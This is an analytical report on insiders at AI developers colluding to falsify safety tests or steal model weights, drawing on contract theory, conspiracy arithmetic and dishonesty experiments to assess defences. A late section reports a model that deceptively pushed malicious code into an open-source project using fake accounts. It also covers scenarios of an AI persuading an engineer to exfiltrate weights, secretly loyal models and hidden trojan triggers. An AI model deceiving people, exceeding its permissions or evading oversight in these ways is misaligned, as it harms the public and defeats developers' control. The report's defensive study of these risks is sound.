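# Insider Collusion at AI Developers to Falsify Safety Evaluations or Steal Model Weights

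## Insiders at AI developers and what they could steal or falsify

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train large AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, and decide whether and how to release them based partly on the results. They depend on insiders who hold passwords, run experiments and sign documents. Collusion is a secret agreement between two or more of these insiders, or between an insider and an outsider, to break rules that others trust them to keep. Colluders could affect people well beyond the company by stealing a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, or by falsifying the tests that everyone else relies on to judge how dangerous the model is.

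### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or decisions, including employees, executives, contractors and the staff of partner companies. *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who used to have access or who know the organisation from within. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the term to AI models that act against their developer's intentions, but here it refers only to people.

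Insiders can cause harm without intending to. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from those who make an honest mistake, such as mistyping an email address. At an AI developer, carelessness endangers ideas more than models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers carry know-how in their heads and can reveal it in a conversation or a conference talk, whereas a developer can keep a model's weights on a few secured servers. The weights can take up terabytes, too much to reveal in conversation, but a careless engineer can still leave a spare copy on a poorly protected machine, where somebody else finds it.

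Malicious insiders act on purpose, for gain or out of a grievance; CISA mentions missed promotions and bonuses. Insiders recruited by an outsider also act on purpose, but the outsider supplies the plan and often the justification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that states are already seeking access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting their own people hired remotely under false pretences. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the US research organisation RAND, described how recruiters work in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Recruiters can simply offer money, but a skilled one finds out what the employee already believes, for example that AI should be open to everyone or that it is moving too fast, and builds a story in which handing something over serves that belief. The recruiter asks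 for small favours first and can later threaten to expose them. A person may therefore start out careless and end up an accomplice under duress, so these categories are more useful for designing defences than for describing how a particular person became involved.

CISA's category of "collusive threats" requires an external partner, so it excludes two colleagues who agree to rig a test, although the definition of collusion used here includes them. A deeper mismatch is that CISA's general definition of an insider threat depends on harm to the organisation. That fits theft well, but a falsified safety test might suit the organisation, or at least the managers who want to ship a product on time, while harming people outside it. A security team whose job is to protect the company from its staff has no obvious reason to look for falsified tests. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA revised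 its guide for insider threat programmes in September 2026 and added material on AI. Among the dangers from privileged insiders in that material, Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists poisoned training data, altered model parameters and sensitive information exposed through unapproved AI tools, but not rigged evaluations.

### Model weights and the people who handle them

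Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them a little at a time over a huge body of data. To answer a question, a computer combines the question with those numbers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer.

Stolen weights are attractive because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These models are old, and prices have since changed. A thief would still need computers, some expertise and the model's architecture (the design that the weights fit into). RAND judged that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might be able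 to infer it from them.

Theft also removes the developer's safeguards against misuse. A developer can watch how customers use its model, cut off those who abuse it, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo partly agreed when it came to economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still save the thief years. He disagreed about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the developer has built a better one.

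RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. The people who work in these settings fall into four broad groups. Researchers train, adjust and examine models. Infrastructure engineers maintain the storage, the computing clusters and the software that serves customers. Security staff control keys and permissions and read the access logs, which gives them unusual power over both the weights and the evidence of who accessed them. The fourth group works for cloud companies, data centres, and customers who host a model on their own premises. The groups need different kinds of access. A researcher may need to run experiments that involve every weight in the model, while someone who only sends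 it questions never needs to see the file that contains the weights.

### What a safety evaluation decides

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, and developers use the results to decide whether to release the model or what safeguards it needs. Testers might have the model attempt a series of break-ins on a practice computer network, or ask it for help that someone making a biological weapon would need, and then score its performance. Other tests check for tendencies, such as deceiving users when that would help the model finish a task.

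A model's evaluation scores can affect whether and how its developer releases it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recounts that 16 large AI companies signed commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. Several developers have also published policies that, as RAND describes them, match a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements the company has promised to meet. Under such a policy, a high score on cyberattack tasks, for example, can delay a release or require the company to add filters and restrict who may use the model. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and mitigate the systemic risks they find.

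The score can also determine how well the developer guards the weights. RAND expected that companies might in future choose security measures for each model according to its assessed risk. A falsely low score could then lead a developer to release a dangerous model to customers and to protect its weights with weaker security.

### One person or several

Some of these acts need only one insider. An employee who can read the weights in full can copy them alone if nothing stops a large transfer. RAND noted in 2024 that much of the software researchers commonly used for debugging and for studying models' inner workings gave its users this access. Nevo illustrated the risk with a hypothetical company whose head is 98 per cent sure, for each of 50 employees, that the employee would never steal the weights. If all 50 have full access and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them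 steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent (Nevo said 37), so the chance of at least one theft is nearly two in three. Nevo chose the 98 per cent figure for the sake of argument, and no one has measured the real one.

The usual safeguard against a lone insider is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. On Nevo's numbers, the chance that the 50 include at least two willing thieves is about 26 per cent, and the chance that they include at least three is about 8 per cent. The thieves would also have to find each other, and anyone who approached a colleague would risk being reported to the security team.

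But this arithmetic depends heavily on people deciding independently. Suppose the 50 are really 25 pairs of close friends who always decide alike. Then the chance of finding a willing pair is about 40 per cent, the same as the chance of finding a single willing thief, and if friends can approve each other's requests, the second signature adds nothing. That is one reason why the US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, advises organisations to consider rotating the duty of joint approval to reduce the risk of collusion. Joint approval still leaves some of that risk because, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains, when different people hold different parts of a process, a wrongdoer has to collude with at least one of the others.

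NIST's glossary entry *two-person control*, the official US definition, requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures. A manager who clicks "approve" on a request she does not understand would not meet this requirement, though she would satisfy a looser version of the rule.

It is harder to say whether falsification requires collusion. One engineer might be able to change a number, but a test result usually comes with a record of the questions, the model's answers and the scoring, along with a written summary. Several people may work on these or have reason to look at them later. A lone falsifier has to hope that nobody compares the summary with the records. If colleagues do, the falsifier needs their help or at least their silence. An executive can sometimes get that silence without an explicit agreement, because the people who noticed want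 to keep their jobs.

### A copy and a claim

Theft of model weights is complete once the copy is elsewhere, and what happens between the thieves afterwards affects their own chances of prison far more than it affects the harm. Because they take a copy, nothing goes missing. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. That is about right for a one-terabyte model if no control intervenes, because the file would take about 13 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit connection. Research that CISA cites, according to Security Today, put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. That average covers many kinds of organisations and incidents, but a response that takes weeks comes too late to stop a copy from leaving.

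Someone has to defend a falsified result for as long as anyone may repeat the test, so falsification becomes harder to hide over time in a way that theft does not. A colleague may rerun the test on the next version of the model. A new head of the team may wonder why the old figures look odd, and an outside auditor or a customer may discover the ability that the model supposedly lacks. Each time, the falsifiers may need to tell a new lie or let another person into the secret.

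Falsified evaluation results can still be hard to expose. Models give varying answers to the same question, and results shift with the wording of the prompt and the effort testers put in, so a second test that disagrees with the first proves little on its own. Developers also replace their models quickly, and few people will bother to retest a model that has left service. Falsification is easier to remedy than theft, however. An honest retest can correct a false result, and if it comes early enough, the company can still withhold the model or add the missing safeguards. A company that recovers stolen weights can't be confident that no other copies exist.

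### Weak tests, leaks and whistleblowers

Falsification means knowingly producing or reporting a false result. Much poor testing doesn't involve this. A team short of time may use too few questions, test an early version of the model, or put little effort into drawing out what it can do. In a hypothetical case, a company requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 30 per cent of a set of tasks. The model solves 31 out of 100. A tester then removes two of the solved tasks as defective, which leaves 29 out of 98, just under the threshold, and the model passes. This is ordinary quality control if the two tasks really were defective and the tester looked just as hard for defects among the tasks the model failed, but it is fraud if the tester removed them to get the model under the threshold. The published figure is the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires evidence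 of what people knew, such as what they wrote to one another at the time.

An insider can also mislead evaluators without altering the test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes hidden triggers that someone with access can plant in a model and that stay inactive during normal testing. The testers would then report honestly what they saw and still be wrong about the model. This is sabotage, and it becomes falsification only if someone who knows about the trigger vouches for the result.

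Stealing weights is related to leaking and whistleblowing but distinct from both. A thief takes the weights in secret for a particular user. A leaker releases protected material to the press or the public, so the developer usually finds out soon. This distinction probably explains why RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to a manager, a regulator or the public. Whistleblowers need to pass on information about conduct, such as a memo or test records, and it is hard to think of a report of wrongdoing that would require the weights themselves. Insiders may not always know which of these they are doing. One pretext Nevo described is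 a supposed journalist who only wants to inform the public about what a model can do.

### Where the evidence comes from

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but this is informed opinion from 32 interviews, and only two of the interviewees were interviewed as specialists in insider threats. Even less is known about falsified evaluations, because to outsiders a successful falsification looks like a genuine pass.

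Direct evidence from AI developers is scarce, so most of the available evidence on collusion comes from other sources. Economists have worked out when accomplices can rely on one another, and experimenters have given pairs and groups of volunteers the chance to lie for money. Interviews and case files record how real offenders found their partners. Courts have tried people for stealing AI and chip technology, and regulators have caught manufacturers in older industries rigging safety tests. Other sources include field studies of auditors and of employees who report misconduct, security analyses of who can access model weights, and research on how well vetting and monitoring identify people who later betray their employers.

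## Theory: when accomplices can rely on one another

Economists usually study collusion inside an organisation using three parties. A principal, such as an owner or a regulator, wants work done well but can't watch it. An agent does the work, and a supervisor inspects it and reports to the principal. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; revised version published 1986) examines how useful the supervisor's reports are when the supervisor and the agent can make a secret deal. At an AI developer, the agent might be the product team that wants to launch a model, the supervisor might be the evaluator who tests it, and the principal is whoever needs the true result.

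### What an inspector's report is worth

In Tirole's example, a worker in a workshop makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample and tells the owner how many faults there were. The owner has to pay before finding out how good the parts are. If the engineer and the worker can't trade favours, the owner need only pay the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner learns the truth and can pay the worker less for bad parts.

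Suppose the worker can reward the engineer in secret. On a flat salary the engineer also loses nothing by lying, so even a small favour is enough to persuade the engineer to lie. In the most extreme version of the example, the owner sees only the delivery, and the engineer can always understate the faults. The pair send whichever report pays them most and split the proceeds. Tirole concludes that the owner would not hire the engineer. The owner does better if some later outcome reflects the quality of the work, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it. This is hard to apply to safety evaluations, since the harm from a dangerous model may come years later, fall on people outside the company, or never happen.

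For convenience, Tirole treats the secret rewards as money, but he expects most of them to take other forms. As evidence, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that managers struggled to get information from foremen about their shops because the foremen mostly sided with the workers. The foremen did this without being bribed, since they spent their days with the people they were supposed to report on.

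### The price of an honest report

Later versions of the model calculate how much it costs to keep the supervisor honest. *Lecture on Contract Theory*, an unsigned set of teaching notes, works through one based on research by Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont. In this version, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, and part of any bribe is lost in the transfer.

Let B be the agent's stake, which here means what the product team loses if the evaluator reports a dangerous capability. The team would pay up to B to stop her. Only a share k of a side payment reaches her, because secret payments are inefficient. She may have to hide the cash, or the favour may not be the one she would have chosen. The team's best offer is therefore worth k × B to her. Let R be the extra reward that the principal gives her for reporting the danger. She does at least as well by telling the truth if

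R ≥ k × B.

Suppose the team will share a bonus of $200,000 if the model launches on time, and k is 0.5. The team can offer her at most $200,000, which would be worth $100,000 to her, so the reward has to be at least $100,000. If the reward were only $60,000, the team could offer her $150,000 and keep $50,000. She would value the offer at $75,000, which is $15,000 more than the reward. If one evaluation in ten turns up a dangerous capability, a $100,000 reward costs the principal an average of $10,000 per evaluation, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model.

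The weak point of this calculation is k. A wire transfer between colleagues is risky and leaves a trail, which keeps k low. But a manager loses almost nothing by recommending someone for promotion, and the promotion may be worth a great deal. In that case k is greater than one, and the reward would have to exceed the team's entire stake.

The principal can also shrink the stake. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) concludes that when an industry might win over its regulators, the organisation's best response is to reduce what the industry stands to gain from regulation. At an AI developer this could mean separating bonuses from launch dates. If the team's stake falls to $20,000, a reward of $10,000 is enough. The teaching notes include a more drastic option for when k is high, which is to ignore the supervisor's report and treat every case alike. A developer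 would then apply its strictest safeguards to every model, whatever the evaluator found. That removes the reason to bribe her but burdens harmless models.

Rewards for bad news can also encourage extortion, as Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) point out. An evaluator who earns $100,000 by failing a model can threaten to fail a safe one unless the team pays her. In their model, the best-designed organisation may tolerate some bribery but never extortion, because extortion punishes people who have behaved well. They recommend requiring hard evidence, so that a supervisor can't simply assert a result. For a safety evaluation, that would mean keeping the questions, answers and scoring so that someone else can check a reported failure.

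Rewards for refusing bribes also go to people who would have refused anyway. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both. If 80 of 100 evaluators would never take a bribe, four-fifths of the money goes to people whose behavior it doesn't change. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) weighs this expense against the damage that the dishonest minority does when the principal lets collusion happen. A company might accept collusion over padded expenses to avoid paying the rewards, but that choice is much harder to defend when the damage would fall on the public.

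All of this assumes that the principal wants the truth. Executives who would rather have a false pass have no reason to offer the evaluator $100,000 for bad news. The principal would then have to be a board, a regulator or a customer with enough power to affect the evaluator's income. Without such a principal, the executives are part of the coalition, and nobody in the model would pay the evaluator to report honestly.

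### Outside auditors

Punishing the team more severely, instead of rewarding the evaluator, can backfire. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows why, using a model in which shareholders rely on an auditor to check a manager. Auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, but a heavier punishment also raises the bribe the manager will pay to avoid it. In the example above, suppose a bad report would also cost the team's members $300,000 in lost jobs. Their stake would rise to $500,000, and the reward needed to keep the evaluator honest would rise from $100,000 to $250,000.

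Kofman and Lawarrée then add a second kind of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude, while external auditors are expensive and assumed never to collude. The best contract may combine them, with the internal auditor checking as usual and an external one brought in at random.

Random audits could replace the reward, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the stake is still $200,000, and an external auditor rechecks a fraction q of evaluations and always recognises a false one. The team then keeps a pass it bought with a bribe only if the evaluation isn't audited, so its best offer is worth $100,000 × (1 − q) to the evaluator. If an audit would cost her $300,000 in lost salary and reputation, her expected loss is $300,000 × q. The two are equal at q = 0.25, so auditing a quarter of evaluations would deter her without any reward. But honest AI test results vary too much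 for an auditor to catch every false one. If the auditor recognises only half of the false results, half of the evaluations must be audited.

The assumption that outsiders never collude may not hold. In a field trial in Gujarat, India, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution as lower than it was. An outside evaluator who hopes for next year's contract with an AI developer also has an incentive to report favorable results.

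Collusion may also leave no false statement for an auditor to expose. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from an agreement, made beforehand, that the supervisor won't look. An evaluator who has agreed not to try very hard, for example, could report her results accurately. The paper shows that the principal can ignore the second kind of collusion if supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information. Safety evaluations may not meet this condition, because drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can take skilled people a long time.

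Dividing the work among several supervisors may make collusion harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) found that splitting tasks and monitoring tools among regulators can leave each regulator less room for a corrupt deal, even when none is especially public-spirited. Two evaluation teams with separate data would be similar, but the benefit would shrink if both teams reported to the manager who wanted to launch the model.

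### Rewards that colluders cannot see

An agent who wants to bribe a monitor has to know how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang, 2018) studies a principal who exploits this by randomising the monitor's reward for honesty and hiding the amount from the agent but not the monitor. The agent then has to guess how large a bribe the monitor would accept.

The principal can save money by keeping secret which evaluators it will reward. Suppose it promises $100,000 for an honest adverse report to just over 40 per cent of evaluators, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. Suppose also that an evaluator who refuses a bribe reports the attempt, which costs the team $300,000. The team can offer $200,000, which is enough to bribe any evaluator but uses up its whole gain. Or it can make a token offer, which only an evaluator with no reward would accept. The token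 offer wins the team $200,000 slightly less than 60 per cent of the time and loses it $300,000 slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, so on average the team loses money. Secretly promising rewards to just over 40 per cent of evaluators therefore deters the team as well as openly promising them to all.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) show in *Sweet Lemons* that, in their model, a scheme that deliberately leaves supervisor and agent unequally informed eliminates collusion. In Ortner and Chassang's more cautious analysis, whether random rewards help depends on what the monitor and the agent already hide from each other. Such schemes also depend on employees keeping their contract terms secret. If an evaluator shows her contract to a friend on the product team, he learns how large a bribe she would accept, and close friends are the people most likely to collude.

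### Why accomplices keep quiet

Nobody can sue an accomplice who takes a bribe and then talks, although the discussion so far has treated the bribe like an ordinary purchase. *Lecture on Contract Theory* divides the research by how it handles this problem. Some economists assume that colluders can enforce their deals, while others ask what makes colluders keep them, such as a person's word, the threat of revenge or the value of a reputation.

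Accomplices can have reason to rely on one another if they expect to go on helping each other. Suppose an evaluator receives favours worth $5,000 a month for staying silent, and each month there is a 90 per cent chance that she and her accomplice will still be working together the next. She can expect favours worth $50,000 in total, so a one-off reward of $30,000 for reporting him won't tempt her. If staff rotation cuts the monthly chance to two in three, the favours are worth only $15,000, and she gains more by reporting him. Tirole similarly argues that long relationships help coalitions to survive, and he sees this as one reason why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. But an evaluator who changes teams every few months may never learn enough to notice a false result.

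Leniency, a reduced penalty for the first colluder who reports the others, works by making colluders fear that one of them will report. Competition authorities use it against price-fixing cartels. Suppose that two people have falsified a test, that exposure would cost each of them $300,000, and that each expects to gain another $50,000 by keeping quiet. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an outsider exposes them, the expected cost of silence is $30,000, so both stay silent. Now the company promises to spare whoever comes forward first. If each suspects there is also a 10 per cent chance that the other will report, the total risk of exposure rises to 19 per cent and the expected cost to $57,000, which is more than the $50,000 gain. Each now has a reason to report, and each knows that the other does too, which makes their suspicion more reasonable.

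Leniency has little effect on two people who trust each other completely. The risk stays at 10 per cent, so both remain silent whatever the company promises. In *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, Massimo Motta and Michele Polo (2003) pointed out that the prospect of a lighter punishment also makes joining a cartel less frightening. Experimenters have since tested leniency on volunteers to see which effect is stronger.

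A reward for reporting can also deter collusion earlier, while the colluders are still negotiating. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* starts from the fact that colluders have to talk, and the agent may then reveal information that the supervisor didn't have. If the principal pays the supervisor for reporting that information, the agent has reason to avoid the conversation. Timing matters most for theft of model weights, because reporting the first approach can prevent a loss that a later confession can't undo.

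### Finding accomplices

A recruiter risks being reported when he first approaches someone. Suppose that each person he approaches joins with probability a, reports him with probability r, and otherwise declines and says nothing, in which case he tries the next person. Quiet refusals only delay the outcome, so the chance that he finds an accomplice before anyone reports him is a/(a + r). To find two accomplices, he has to succeed twice in a row, which has probability (a/(a + r))².

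In an invented example, a is 0.1 and r is 0.3 among ordinary colleagues, while a is 0.5 and r is 0.05 among people with close ties. A two-person rule forces a lone thief to find one accomplice, and a three-person rule forces him to find two. The extra approval cuts his chance of finding enough accomplices from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent (0.25²) among ordinary colleagues, but only from about 91 per cent to 83 per cent among people with close ties.

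Encouraging staff to report suspicious approaches has a similarly uneven effect. A campaign that doubles r would cut the recruiter's chance of finding two accomplices from about 6 per cent to 2 among ordinary colleagues, and from 83 per cent to 69 among close friends. A company may therefore do more to make collusion harder by choosing approvers who don't know each other well than by adding a third approver who is friends with the first two.

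The formula probably overstates the recruiter's risk in one respect and understates it in another. Few recruiters open with an explicit request to commit a crime. They can complain about the company or ask a hypothetical question, and watch the reaction before saying anything a colleague could report, which lowers r. But the formula also assumes an endless supply of candidates and leaves out the continuing risk from those who declined. In the example of ordinary colleagues, 60 per cent of the people the recruiter approaches say no and keep quiet, but each of them can still come forward later, when the weights turn up or an investigator starts asking questions.

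A thief may be able to use any of several engineers with access, but a falsifier needs the particular colleagues who ran the test or will read its records. If there are two, both must agree, and even a quiet refusal from either can ruin the plan. The chance that both agree is a², which is 1 per cent among the ordinary colleagues and 25 per cent among the close friends. These figures assume that silence is as hard to obtain as active help, but a colleague who would never alter a score might well decide not to ask about an altered one.

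### How long a secret lasts

Accomplices also have to keep the secret afterwards. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a conspiracy of N people comes to light within t years, if each has a probability p of exposing it in any one year:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people gives the secret away in a year. Grimes treats this as a steady rate and calculates the chance of exposure over the whole period. For three people at 5 per cent a year, the inner part is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143, so the chance of exposure over two years is 1 − e^(−0.285), or about 25 per cent. Multiplying the yearly chances directly, as 1 − 0.95⁶, gives 26 per cent, so the two methods give nearly the same result for a group this small.

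The 5 per cent is an assumption, and Grimes's own estimates are far lower. He calculated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, three people have a 0.002 per cent chance of exposure over two years. Grimes was interested in supposed conspiracies of many thousands, such as a faked moon landing, where even a tiny p makes exposure likely. For a handful of engineers, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on the value chosen for p.

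His estimates have drawn several criticisms. Three exposed secrets are weak evidence about secrets that remain hidden, whose keepers may have been more discreet. For the surveillance programme he counted about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole staff, although many of them can't have known about it. Overcounting the people who knew makes each one look more discreet. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, independently of the others, though a person's first doubts may well come from a colleague's. The formula as first published was also mathematically flawed, because it multiplies the elapsed time by the current rate. If the conspirators gradually die off, the calculated chance that the secret has already come out can therefore fall, which is impossible.

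Nobody has measured p, k, a or r at an AI developer, so the models can't show whether collusion there is common or rare, or whether a particular control is worth its cost. Changing the invented values raised the chance of recruiting two accomplices from 6 per cent to 83 per cent. The economic models also leave out much that might matter. In Tirole's model, the supervisor cares only about income, so loyalty and conscience don't affect what he reports. The models are more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how often people report an improper approach from a friend.

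### AI systems as accomplices and persuaders

The calculations so far assume that accomplices are people, who can refuse or report the plot, and this gives the company some protection. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could weaken this protection on the scale of whole countries. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a small group would not need it if AI systems could do their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* also raises the concern that someone inside a developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and that these loyalties might pass to later models.

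The same reasoning applies to a theft or a falsified test. If an AI system could do the work of both accomplices in a conspiracy of three, the instigator would not have to approach anyone. Only one person would know the secret instead of three, which by Grimes's formula would lower the chance of exposure over two years from about 25 per cent to 10.

An AI accomplice has to be capable of the task and willing to do it, though an insider who can retrain a model might remove its refusals. It also needs the right permissions. If a control requires two named people to approve a transfer, an AI system can't supply the second approval unless it can use somebody's account. It also has to leave no record that anyone reads, which is hard where the company logs what its AI systems do. An AI accomplice might even report the instigator. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites research settings in which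 models passed on information without telling the people who had deployed them. The memorandum treats this as a danger because the information might be classified, but it is a risk for a would-be thief too. The memorandum adds that models don't necessarily behave in ordinary use as they do in artificial tests.

AI could also help to persuade human staff. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted the code from one false account, endorsed it from another, and emailed the project's maintainer to press for its acceptance. People noticed and the attempt failed. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. A company that counts approvals by account, without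 checking who is behind each one, could be fooled by a fake colleague in the same way.

Levy and colleagues also wrote five scenarios in which an AI system talks someone into weakening human control over AI. In one, the system forms an emotional bond with a lead security engineer and persuades the engineer to take the model's weights out of the company. Eight researchers, most of whom had commented on drafts of the paper, assessed the scenarios. On average, they thought that a scheming AI system would make the harmful decision about 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than a non-scheming one would. They disagreed widely about which scenarios were most dangerous, and some doubted that an emotional bond would have much effect. Those who gave low estimates tended to stress obstacles, such as software that monitors the AI system's messages, while those who gave high estimates tended to assume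 that the system had already got past them.

The scenarios involve an AI system acting on its own plan, but a human recruiter could use the same skills. If, for illustration, AI persuasion raised the share of ordinary colleagues willing to join from 10 to 35 per cent and left the share who report at 30 per cent, the chance of finding two accomplices would rise from 6 to 29 per cent. Levy and colleagues note that persuasion can also make people wary. If it doubled the share who report as well, the chance would be about 14 per cent. Levy and colleagues recommend requiring several people to authorise any transfer of weights, with no way for staff to bypass the rule. The persuader would then have to win over more than one person, but the rule helps less if all of them take advice from the same AI system.

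## Laboratory experiments on dishonesty in pairs and groups

Experimenters can test ideas about collusion by giving volunteers a chance to lie for money and changing one condition at a time, such as who profits or how long partners stay together. The volunteers are mostly students playing for small sums, but the experimenters know how often honest players would have won, a baseline nobody has for a real company.

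### Matching dice

For *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi recruited 316 undergraduates in Jena, Germany, and put most of them in pairs. Player A rolled a die in private and typed a number into a computer. Player B saw that number, rolled another die in private and typed a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 apiece. Otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

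Nobody else saw the dice, so no single report can be shown to be a lie. But honest pairs would match one time in six, or about 3.3 times in 20 rounds, and the 20 pairs in the main version reported an average of 16.3 matches. Honest pairs would miss about 16.7 times, so B players reported roughly 13 of those misses, or 78 per cent, as matches. A players lied as well, since their average report was 5.0 and a fair die averages 3.5. Half of the B players reported a match in every round, which would happen less than once in a thousand trillion games if both players were honest.

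The experimenters also changed what B could earn and had 36 people, each working alone, roll and report both dice. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each version.

| Version | Average matches in 20 rounds | Misses turned into matches |
|---|---|---|
| Both players earn the matching number | 16.3 | 78% |
| B earns €6 for any match | 15.3 | 72% |
| B earns €1 for any match | 12.2 | 53% |
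| One person rolls both dice | 11.0 | 46% |
| B earns €1 whether or not they match | 8.3 | 30% |
| Everyone is honest (expected) | 3.3 | 0% |

People lied more with a partner than alone, even though the partner was a witness. The version in which B earns a flat €1 most closely resembles an evaluator on a fixed salary who tests a model for a team with a launch bonus. Fixed pay cut the lying by more than half, but B still lied about 30 per cent of the time, despite having nothing to gain from it and being paired with a stranger who could not return the favour. In Tirole's workshop, by contrast, a flat salary was enough to get the truth as long as nobody could trade favours.

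A's pay mattered about as much as B's, although only B could decide whether the numbers matched. B players lied less when A had less to gain, so they seem to have lied partly to help A. If evaluators behave similarly, cutting the product team's launch bonus could make the evaluators more honest, even if their own pay stays the same.

Weisel and Shalvi repeated two versions of the experiment with 236 students in Nottingham. Doubling the payoffs did not measurably change how much people lied. Adding £2 to every round, whatever the players reported, seemed to reduce lying when both stood to gain, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, a later study, notes that another team reran the main version and found a similar but smaller effect. Replications matter in this field because journals have retracted several papers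 on dishonesty after allegations of faked data.

### What many experiments have in common

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 123 versions of 21 such tasks, with 10,923 participants. To compare games with different payoffs, they scored each group by how far it went from honesty towards the largest possible lie:

score = (reported earnings − honest earnings) / (maximum earnings − honest earnings).

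In the dice game, an honest player earns an average of €0.58 a round (3.5 × 1/6), and the most a player can earn is €6. A pair that reports two fours therefore scores (4 − 0.58)/(6 − 0.58), or 63 per cent. A score of zero means a group's average earnings matched those expected from honest play.

The average score was 36 per cent. This counts against the simplest economic view, that people who can't be caught lie as much as they can. But the scores ranged from about zero to 96 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular group will do. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticised an earlier meta-analysis of lying by individuals on these grounds, arguing that even studies built around a private coin flip are too different to combine. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the average, though they have some of the same problem.

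Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two, which suggests that adding people doesn't by itself make a group more honest. A three-person rule could still help, because an insider would have to risk approaching one more colleague. The experiments leave out that risk, since the experimenters form the groups and players typically have nobody to report to.

Paying partners equally also made no significant difference across the pooled experiments, which weakens Weisel and Shalvi's conclusion that people lie most when both players gain equally. *Collaborative Dishonesty* compared many different tasks, and the differences between them may have hidden a real effect in the dice game. Even so, it would be risky to design a pay system based on the dice game alone.

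Overall, groups scored about 18 percentage points lower when their lies took money from other participants or a charity rather than from the experimenters. Most of this difference came from tasks in which group members reported at the same time. The difference was not significant when they decided together or one after another. Several people work on most safety evaluations in turn, so reminding staff of the public danger may have less effect than one would expect from the overall figure.

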